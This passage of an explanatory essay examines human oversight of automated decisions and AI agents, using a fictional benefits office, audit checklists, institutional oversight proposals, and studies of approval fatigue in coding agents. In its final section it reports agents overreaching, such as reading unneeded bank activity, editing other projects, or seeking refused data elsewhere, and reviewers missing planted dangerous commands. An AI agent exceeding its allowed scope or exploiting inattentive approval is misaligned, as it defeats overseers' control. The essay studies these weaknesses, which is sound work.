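Tutors particularly liked the filter and the sharing page. Their sense of mastery rose in all but one case. However, most felt no more connected to other people, and the workload seemed slightly less tolerable. They still doubted that their comments mattered, with good reason, since there had been only one revision in three months.

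They also contradicted one another, because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave. The researchers argue that no interface can fix this, since somebody in charge has to set the standard. The study had no comparison group, gave tutors only about three weeks with the new interface and did not count missed errors. It is evidence about what makes the work discouraging, which may affect how carefully people do it over the years.

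### What an auditor can check

The EDPS report and checklist try to turn the four conditions into office practice. The report builds on Sterz and colleagues but replaces self-control with "agency", the ability to override the system when appropriate. That overlaps with causal power and could leave out attention, although the report does recommend planted errors and other ways to keep reviewers alert. The checklist is for EU institutions to assess themselves, and it states that it is not a formal test of compliance. Even so, an auditor could check many of its items:

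| Checklist item | What an auditor could examine | What might remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum workload per shift | Rotas and time logs | Whether reviewers used the time to read the files |
| Job description that mentions overriding | The document | Whether managers tolerate overrides |
| Authority to halt the system without reprisal | Past halts, and what happened to the people who ordered them | Whether others kept quiet out of fear |
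| Record and analysis of every override | The logs | Whether the overrides were right |
| Regular planted errors | Reviewers' speed and accuracy | How many real errors they miss |
| Regular tests without the software | Reviewers' scores | Whether they use the same skill when the software is on |

The last two items provide the best evidence because they measure what reviewers do. Documents take less work to check, but a requirement to produce them is also easier to satisfy. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes, among other methods, checking that an operator can take control and that the organisation has documented its oversight. The Polish job centres might have passed the first test, since their advisers could override the system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that without concrete standards, an organisation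 could justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one.

The checklist also suggests using override frequency as a performance measure. This could backfire if managers turned the measure into a target, because caseworkers could meet it by overturning correct decisions.

But the checklist does fill a gap in the AI Act by addressing the organisation that uses the system. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias falls on the company that provides the system, although the organisation that uses it controls some of the causes, such as how it arranges the work.

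### Do these measures only repair the checkpoint?

A critic could object that all this effort goes into helping a person at the end of the process catch errors that better software or a different procedure would have prevented. The objection has some force. Suppose 200 of the benefits office's 500 errors come from one payslip format that the software misreads. Caseworkers who catch 40% of them will correct 80 in this batch and face the same errors in the next. Correcting the software would remove all 200 permanently. Buçinca and colleagues' experiment also suggests that a redesigned screen can reduce over-reliance without making decisions more accurate overall.

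The objection is strongest against measures that change only the screen. A workload limit changes how many claims the office can process, and the authority to halt the system gives caseworkers power over more than one claim at a time. If somebody analyses the overrides, the office may discover the payslip problem and have the supplier fix it. In its checklist, the EDPS similarly advises against using a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly.

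Some checkpoints also have to stay, however good the software becomes, because some claimants have a legal right to human intervention. Repairing those checkpoints is worthwhile in itself for these claimants.

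## Oversight by organisations and the public

More time, better screens and prompt feedback help caseworkers only after the fictional benefits office has decided to use the software. If the software is unsuitable for judging claims, caseworkers can correct some of its decisions but usually can't stop the office from using it. Several legal scholars therefore want the main safeguard to be oversight by the organisation that chooses the software and the public it serves, rather than review of individual cases.

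### How a reviewer can make bad software look safe

Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that requiring human review can do harm even when legislators mean well. People worry that an algorithm will make mistakes or ignore something important. The promise of human review reassures them, so the agency adopts the algorithm. If the reviewer then misses the mistakes, the promise has only removed the scrutiny that might have stopped the agency from adopting the algorithm.

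Green's main example is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 ruling on risk scores in sentencing. The court had doubts about the scores' accuracy and fairness, but allowed them because judges could use their discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that all the court's doubts return if it does. Green is right that the court relied on judges' discretion to fix a problem with the scores themselves, although a score might still prompt a judge to look harder at a case without settling it.

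Human review can also protect an agency's leaders from blame. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but when critics raised concerns, it described the algorithm as only a "second opinion" for staff to review. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a false facial-recognition match, and the police chief blamed sloppy detective work. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, so a detective would have had to reject 24 of every 25 matches. Green accepts that the detectives could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible.

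These examples don't prove that the agencies would have given up their algorithms if they couldn't have cited a human reviewer. But some laws explicitly make human review a condition of using an algorithm. Washington State, for example, allows agencies to use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only if a person meaningfully reviews those decisions.

Better reviewers would not resolve every objection either. Someone who opposes police surveillance may be more worried by a system that identifies every protester correctly than by one that makes mistakes, and a reviewer who corrected those mistakes would make the system harder to oppose.

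### Justify it, test it, then ask the public

Green proposes **institutional oversight** as an alternative for high-stakes decisions. An agency would first have to justify its use of an algorithm and its plan for oversight, and the public would then review that justification.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report. It has to show that the use does not cross a "red line", such as police facial recognition, which Green would ban however accurate it became. It then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. To count as trustworthy, an algorithm must pass tests of accuracy and fairness on the task in question, and outsiders must be able to examine its code and data. Green combines the two considerations like this:

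| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows it helps | People alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows it helps |

In the benefits office, checking whether an income falls below a limit needs little discretion, while deciding whether a claimant had a good reason for missing a deadline needs a lot. The report might therefore support automating the income check and leaving the decision about the missed deadline to caseworkers, even though both are part of the same claim.

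If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency must also provide evidence that the combination works. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and can show where the collaboration fails. The agency would then test the most promising remedies on practitioners. It could adopt the algorithm only if these tests suggested that decisions would improve and that people could do the checking expected of them. Afterwards it would keep monitoring, for example by comparing overrides across racial groups.

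The benefits office could run such a test on old claims with known answers. In the earlier example, the office would have learned before sending claimants any letters that review raised the number of errors from 500 to 585. But the test would need realistic working conditions, because caseworkers who have ten minutes per file in a laboratory may do much worse with twenty seconds at their desks.

In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and may not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body approves it. Green's local model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The department reports on the technology's uses, effects and governance, and the council discusses the report at a public meeting before approving or rejecting the proposal. For state and federal agencies,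 Green would extend the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft rule, invites comments and explains how the final version takes account of them. Courts can check whether the agency did so. Green does not say how often these procedures have stopped a bad system.

### Nine jobs for a human in the loop

An agency can't test whether its reviewers succeed unless it knows what they are for. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, identify nine roles that a lawmaker might want a person to fill. Applied to a caseworker, they look like this:

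| Role | The caseworker is there to | What the caseworker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias and decisions that don't suit the circumstances | Evidence, and power to change the decision |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the software when it fails | Practice at working without it |
| Justificatory | Give the claimant reasons | Insight into how the software decided |
| Dignitary | Treat the claimant as a person | Time to listen |
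| Accountability | Answer for the decision | Real control, if the blame is to be fair |
| Stand-in | Show that the office has done something | Little more than to be there |
| Friction | Slow the process down | A pace that the software can't override |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job | Employment |
| Interface | Help claimants deal with the software | Knowledge of the system and of claimants |

One person can fill several roles, and only some of them are meant to make decisions more accurate. A caseworker who explains a refusal well but can't change it succeeds in the justificatory role but not the corrective one. If the law requires only "human review", the office can defend this arrangement by whichever standard it meets.

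Naming the reviewer's role also exposes hidden aims. Professionals who want to keep their jobs may argue that they catch the machine's errors. Crootof and colleagues point out that if the aim is to catch errors, lawmakers could require better software instead. They suggest that regulators reward organisations that honestly explain what their reviewers are for, and penalise those that refuse. Few companies would admit in writing that they hired someone to take the blame, so this would work better for some roles than others.

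Michigan's unemployment agency shows the value and limits of the corrective role. Its software, MIDAS, flagged people for fraud and sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them didn't check. If they didn't reply, MIDAS began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of the findings that a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed in other ways, but review probably spared many people a false accusation.

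After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud finding. That was an improvement, but a process that wrongly accuses people 44% of the time is still terrible. Green's proposal would have required the agency to show, before using MIDAS, that the software was reliable enough to accuse anyone.

### Rules for the whole system

Crootof and colleagues argue that a lawmaker who wants a person in the loop should regulate the whole human-machine system, including training, workload and the organisation around it. They give three American examples:

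- **Railways.** Regulations on automatic train control cover the position of displays, the order of controls and the feedback operators receive about what the automation did and why. Companies must record their assumptions about human performance so that they can later compare them with experience.
- **Nuclear plants.** Since the Three Mile Island accident, certain applicants for permission to build a reactor have had to submit a control-room design that reflects the latest human-factors research. The regulator's design guidelines run to 563 pages.
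- **Medical devices.** Makers of certain devices must run human-factors tests to show that the intended users can use them effectively.

The medical-device rule comes closest to requiring evidence that oversight works. But evidence that someone can use a resuscitation aid doesn't show that a reviewer can catch software's mistakes. Green found in 2022 that no policy on government algorithms required agencies to test people and algorithms together before use.

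While the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* called for the law to require such tests. The final Act's article on oversight does not explicitly require a trial with reviewers. The article won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so its effects are not yet known.

Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of the Act for dividing duties between providers and users in a way that left nobody responsible for the whole. The final Act requires more of the organisation that uses a system, but Laux and Ruschemeier note that its focus is still on providers.

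The context can extend beyond the organisation. Many American states require doctors to consult an algorithm before they prescribe controlled drugs such as opioids. The company that makes one such algorithm, NarxCare, insists that its score does not replace the doctor's judgment. But a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high-risk score may face prosecution for overprescribing, and a clearer screen or a training course would not reduce that risk.

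Crootof and colleagues call the three American schemes successful, but they don't compare accident rates with and without them. All three schemes deal with dangers to life, which can justify the expense of detailed rules and expert regulators. Crootof and colleagues accept that such heavy regulation may not be worthwhile elsewhere, and that sometimes having a person in the loop isn't worthwhile either. A lawmaker could instead require audits, make companies disclose their reasons, or give people a right to contest decisions.

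### Designing for distrust

Moving oversight up a level also creates new overseers, who can be incompetent or have bad incentives of their own. Democracies have long faced this problem with officials, and respond with elections, courts and the separation of powers. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argues that people can reasonably trust a democracy because its institutions take distrust for granted. Johann Laux, one of Gaube's co-authors, applies this idea of **institutionalised distrust** to AI oversight through six principles. In the benefits office, they might work like this:

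- **Justification.** The office provides evidence that its overseers are competent.
- **Periodic mandates.** Outside auditors serve limited terms, so they have less reason to please the office in the hope of being hired again.
- **Collective decisions.** Several people make the most serious decisions, so one careless or corrupt person can do less harm.
- **Limited powers.** No single body both sets the rules and judges whether the office has followed them.
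- **Accountability.** Claimants can appeal and take the office to court.
- **Transparency.** The office publishes how its oversight works and how well it performs.

These principles can conflict. For example, rotation may remove an auditor who has just learned how the software works. Laux expects the principles to help with bad incentives, but is less confident that they will make overseers more competent.

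Collective decisions also depend on the size of the group. The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches makes a false match harder to act on, but Laux notes that two people are usually too few to gain much from pooling their judgments. If each caseworker is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, two caseworkers would disagree on 18% of claims, with no majority. A majority of three would be right about 97% of the time. But if the same misleading payslip fools all three, the extra people add very little.

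Laux derives the principles from democratic theory and has not tested them on working systems. They are most useful for finding weak points in a plan, such as an auditor whose income depends on the company they audit.

### What each layer can see

Gaube and colleagues expect people in all three of their layers (real-time, systemic and compliance) to monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. People can also pass a problem to another layer when they lack the information or power to solve it.

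In one hiring example, software transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's suitability. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower the score. A hiring manager can spot a bad recording and ignore the score. A technician can see scores falling across a group and switch off the scoring. A compliance officer can judge whether a reported pattern amounts to unfair treatment and, if so, have the scoring stopped or corrected.

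In the benefits office, the layers might divide the work as follows:

| Layer | What this person can see | What this person may miss | What this person can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker (real-time) | One claimant's documents and explanation | Whether similar claimants are treated alike | This decision, before the letter goes out |
| Analyst (systemic) | Refusals, overrides and appeals across all 10,000 claims | A claimant's reason for missing a deadline | The software, the workload and the choice of claims for review |
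| Compliance officer (compliance) | Complaints, contracts and legal duties | Technical faults that nobody reports | Whether the office may go on using the software |

Suppose the software normally refuses 20% of self-employed claimants, and a faulty update raises this to 40%. A caseworker who reviews 100 claims in a day, ten of them from self-employed people, would see about four refusals among those ten instead of two. But four or more would occur on about one day in eight even at the normal rate, so such a day would be unlikely to stand out. An analyst looking at 1,000 self-employed claims would see about 400 refusals instead of 200 and would almost certainly notice the change.

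The analyst still wouldn't know whether the extra refusals were wrong, because a change in the benefit rules could also have caused them. To find out, the analyst would need caseworkers to review a sample of the files. If they found that the software had stopped subtracting business expenses from income, the analyst could have the error corrected. The compliance officer could then make the office pay the claimants it had wrongly refused.

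### The claimant an audit misses

Looking at totals is a good way to find common faults, but it usually misses the individuals harmed. If the office audits 200 of its 10,000 decisions, each claimant has a 2% chance of being in the sample. Even if the software improved so that only 100 decisions were wrong, the audit would find two of them on average.

An audit can miss a small group entirely. Suppose that, among 10,000 claimants, the software wrongly refuses all 20 whose surnames contain a character it can't read. This raises the overall error rate by only 0.2 percentage points, and a random audit of 200 files would miss all of them about two times in three.

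Combining system review with individual appeals deals with much of this problem. According to Crootof and colleagues, audits help correct errors, while rights to contest a decision protect people's dignity. A claimant who appeals only has to show that the software was wrong in their own case, not that it fails other people too.

Appeals can also improve the system review. In the earlier example, the software misread one payslip format and made 200 errors. If one claimant appeals and wins, the office can search for every other claim with that format and correct the remaining 199 decisions, including decisions about people who would never have appealed. Somebody has to be responsible for that search, because an office that treats each appeal as a private dispute will correct only one decision and the software will keep making the same mistake.

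### Delay, capture and missing checks

Public approval takes time, which can mean more wrong decisions if the algorithm is an improvement. Suppose the office handles 10,000 claims a month, caseworkers alone get 10% wrong and the software gets 5% wrong. A six-month approval process would then cause 3,000 extra wrong decisions. If the software instead gets 15% wrong, the same delay prevents 3,000. The office can't know which error rate is right until it has tested the software, so it makes sense to test early and to reserve the full procedure for high-stakes decisions, as Green proposes.

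Software also changes after approval. A council that had to vote on every update would soon stop reading the reports. It could instead approve the software on conditions, such as requiring the office to suspend it if audits find that more than a set share of refusals were wrong. This would mean fewer meetings, but the council would depend on whoever ran the audits.

That makes capture possible, in which the people under supervision gain control of their supervisors. The council would depend on the agency and its supplier for most of its information, and suppliers can afford lobbyists while benefit claimants usually can't. Technical rules can also lead to capture. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) warns that the AI Act's reliance on technical standards and conformity assessments risks shifting regulatory power to private companies. Rotating auditors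 and publishing their results would make capture harder, though a small city may struggle to find enough qualified auditors.

A council can also represent its voters faithfully and still approve something unjust. If harsh fraud software saves money, most voters may support it because they will never claim the benefit. Green's red lines would rule out some of these uses, but in other cases claimants need legal rights that a majority can't vote away.

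Public review may become a formality, just as a caseworker's approval of an automated decision can. The Social Science Research Council reports that researchers have dismissed the human in the loop as "procedural theater", and the same would be true of a public consultation held after the agency has signed the contract. Green's requirement that approval come before use reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because an agency may have spent years and millions on the software before it writes the report.

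Several layers of oversight can also be worse than one if the people in each rely on the others. Suppose two reviewers would each catch 40% of wrong decisions alone. If they work just as carefully together and their misses are independent, they catch 64%. But if each becomes less careful because the other is there, and so catches only 20%, together they catch 36%, fewer than one careful reviewer would. This risk arises in Gaube and colleagues' hiring example, and in their air traffic control example they list unclear responsibilities between controllers and supervisors as a way oversight could fail.

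An office can reduce this risk by giving each layer a different question. The caseworker would decide whether a claimant is entitled to money, the analyst would check whether the software has started treating a group differently, and the compliance officer would check whether the office has put right the problems already reported. One senior manager would be responsible for any gaps between them. The office could also plant errors in the monthly statistics, as it does in individual files. If nobody noticed a false doubling of refusals within a week or two, the manager would know that the analyst's layer was not working in practice.

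## Approving the actions of AI agents

Once the fictional benefits office knows that its software has stopped subtracting business expenses, somebody has to correct the claims it got wrong. The analyst might give the job to an AI agent, which would find the self-employed people whose claims were refused since the faulty update, recalculate their incomes, correct the records and write to them. The analyst would then have to judge a series of actions while the agent is still choosing the next ones, whereas a caseworker who reviews a claim judges one finished output.

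Mistakes can build up over a long task. If a task has 20 steps and each has an independent 2% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is about one in three, and later steps may depend on that mistake.

The person overseeing an agent is often also its user, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, and so wants the job finished. Every careful check uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. A developer interviewed by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) for *Let the Agent Do It?* said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

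### Six prompts for one task

The agent might ask for approval six times:

| The agent asks to | The analyst sees | The analyst would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Start on its plan | "Find affected claims, recalculate, correct, notify" | What happens if a claimant's expenses are missing |
| Read the claims folder | The folder's name | That it also contains medical letters |
| Run a script called "recalculate" | The script's name | That the script counts missing expenses as zero |
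| Run other scripts without asking again | A button | What those scripts will do, though the agent hasn't written them yet |
| Update 214 records | The number of records | Whether the old figures can be restored |
| Send 214 letters | One sample letter | Whether the other 213 are right |

Suppose 30 of the 214 claimants never sent in their expenses. The script that the analyst approved at the third prompt refuses them again. At the sixth prompt, the sample letter looks fine, but 30 people are about to receive a second wrong refusal. The analyst could have opened the script, but nothing marked the third prompt as more important than the others. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a human in the loop is not a meaningful control if that person gets the wrong evidence or arrives after the change that matters.

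A refusal can be unclear too. If the analyst refuses access to the folder because of the medical letters, the agent may look for the same information elsewhere. The analyst may have meant "not this folder" or "no medical information at all", but the prompt has only one button for both. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach.

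### What a 97% approval rate means

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off. Anthropic's engineers call it **approval fatigue** when people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

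The 97% approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are approving requests without checking them, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% of requests were bad. The higher rejection rate for plans is also ambiguous, because users may find more to change in a plan than in a routine command.

Experienced users approve more automatically, but they also interrupt more. Blockchain News reports that an earlier Anthropic study found new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it 750 times. New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users may have switched from approving each action to stepping in when they see a need. The agent asked about every action by default, according to The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice*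 (2026), which reprints part of the study, so some of these users may just have changed a setting they disliked.

Planting errors shows more about how well people check an agent's actions than measuring how often they approve them. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

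This is good evidence that people miss a lot, but it has limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than most users. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic was also testing its own product. It doesn't report how often auto mode blocked safe commands, so the comparison covers the catch rate (h) but not the false-override rate (f).

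People give more flattering accounts of their own care. In Salerno and colleagues' survey of 107 software practitioners, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, and a third admitted they had become less careful over time.

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues think the problem goes beyond tired users approving actions without checking them. In their view, people who leave a task to an agent gradually lose the attention, critical judgment and knowledge they need to oversee it. They conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", which is Bainbridge's irony applied to agents. Companies may also use people's approvals to train agents. If tired users approve whatever reads well, training could produce agents whose plans read well, and the next user would have even less reason to look closely.

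For evidence about agents, the paper draws on some small studies of developers. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in mid-2025. Twelve worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did, and Passi is also an author of the position paper. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. When they reviewed the results, some took shortcuts:

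- They assumed that the agent had followed its plan.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know, where they were least able to check it.

The developers set limits beforehand, worked out plans with the agent and gave it small tasks, so it may have been reasonable to watch it less closely.

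Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, observed four engineers doing one coding task with an agent. The engineers put most effort into planning, and their attention fell once the agent started writing code. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the finished script contained.

Both studies suggest that people check agents superficially, but neither shows that anyone lost an ability. The researchers didn't test the same people before and after months of using agents, and a developer who skims code today may still be able to read it well. Mitchell and colleagues rely on research from other fields for evidence of lasting harm, including the Polish colonoscopy study, whose results have other possible explanations. They also cite people's own accounts, some from blogs and Reddit. They describe the training loop as potential and give no example of an agent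 that has gone through it.

People might adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues respond that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for a person to authorise. This difference may make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people can't do it, and the rise in interruptions among experienced users could be a sign that some are learning.

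The paper's main recommendation is that developers give overseers' needs at least as much weight as agents' capabilities. This doesn't depend on the claim about lost skills, because inattention is reason enough to redesign the prompts, even if it goes away after a night's sleep.

### Fewer prompts, drafts and better summaries

The simplest remedy is to ask for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending too many actions to a reviewer who is getting tired can make an agent less safe. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests logging low-risk steps for a later check and generally requiring a preview, confirmation or approval for high-impact ones, such as payments. Anthropic went further in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. Auto mode blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible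 or aimed outside the user's environment, and lets most others run without asking for approval.

Fewer prompts won't be enough if people respond as Anthropic's testers did, since they missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Something also has to identify which actions matter. A check for destructive commands wouldn't detect the danger in the benefits office script, because the script only does arithmetic.

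Another remedy is to make actions reversible. The agent could work on a copy of the records and leave its letters as drafts. If the analyst then compared 20 of the 214 drafts with the claimants' files, there would be about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 30 wrong refusals. The check takes an hour or two but doesn't require the analyst to follow every step. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should also state whether an action can be undone. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that some actions can't be. For example, the office can't recall a letter that a claimant has read.

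Agents could also give users a better account of their work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of an agent that browses the web, each with 12 people. In the first, participants used a detailed record of the agent's steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

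The researchers then designed a screen that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the final study, people found errors faster with it (g = −0.65 for time) but were hardly more accurate (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). Twelve people are too few to rule out a useful gain in accuracy, and the benefits analyst needed to see an assumption like "missing expenses counted as zero". But an organisation that measured only speed and confidence would conclude that the new screen worked very well.

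Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, rotation, planted errors and regular practice without the agent. Most of the evidence for these measures comes from other kinds of work, and they are hard to apply when people supervise their own agents. A developer working alone, for example, has nobody to take the next shift. The benefits office has other staff, so it could assign approval of the letters to someone who has no deadline to meet. Mitchell and colleagues call this role separation.

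### Limits set in advance

The analyst could decide beforehand what the agent may do, instead of approving each step. For example, the agent could be allowed to read income records but not medical letters, and to write only to a copy, but not to send anything. Baum and Laux favour this kind of anticipatory oversight for agents.

The case for enforcing limits in software is strong. A software limit applies to the fiftieth action as strictly as to the first. People set it at the start, when the engineers in Catalan and colleagues' study were paying most attention. It also works when nobody has noticed a problem. If the agent can't send letters, it can't send a claimant a wrong one, whatever happened in the earlier steps.

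*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, in an experiment with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies based on a plan. Planning ahead seems to have helped mainly by preventing these actions, as it did less to improve people's success in stopping them once they were visible.

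A larger experiment suggests the opposite. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Ting Yan had participants supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the day's goals required, such as reading bank activity to help with a travel budget. According to Salerno and colleagues, the rules that the 113 participants wrote in advance blocked less of this overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to an AI model.

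The main reason may be that participants set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to decide when prompted. They then approved most of the overreach themselves. Choosing "ask" was understandable because the rules covered broad categories, such as spending money and sending information, both of which included actions the task required. A complete ban would have stopped the agent from doing its job.

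The experiment therefore shows what happens when people write their own rules in broad categories, but it provides less evidence about firm, narrow limits. The analyst can forbid the agent to send letters and still let it draft them, with almost no downside. But narrow limits take more thought, and people don't always make the effort. For example, many Claude Code users have written rules that let the agent run any Python script, which in practice allows it to do almost anything.

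An agent can do the wrong thing even within a well-chosen limit. One of the developers in Salerno and colleagues' study gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it also changed others. In the benefits office, the faulty script reads only the income records, writes only to the copy and sends nothing. It follows every rule the analyst has set but still refuses 30 people who may be owed money. The analyst will find this out only by comparing the drafts with the claimants' files.
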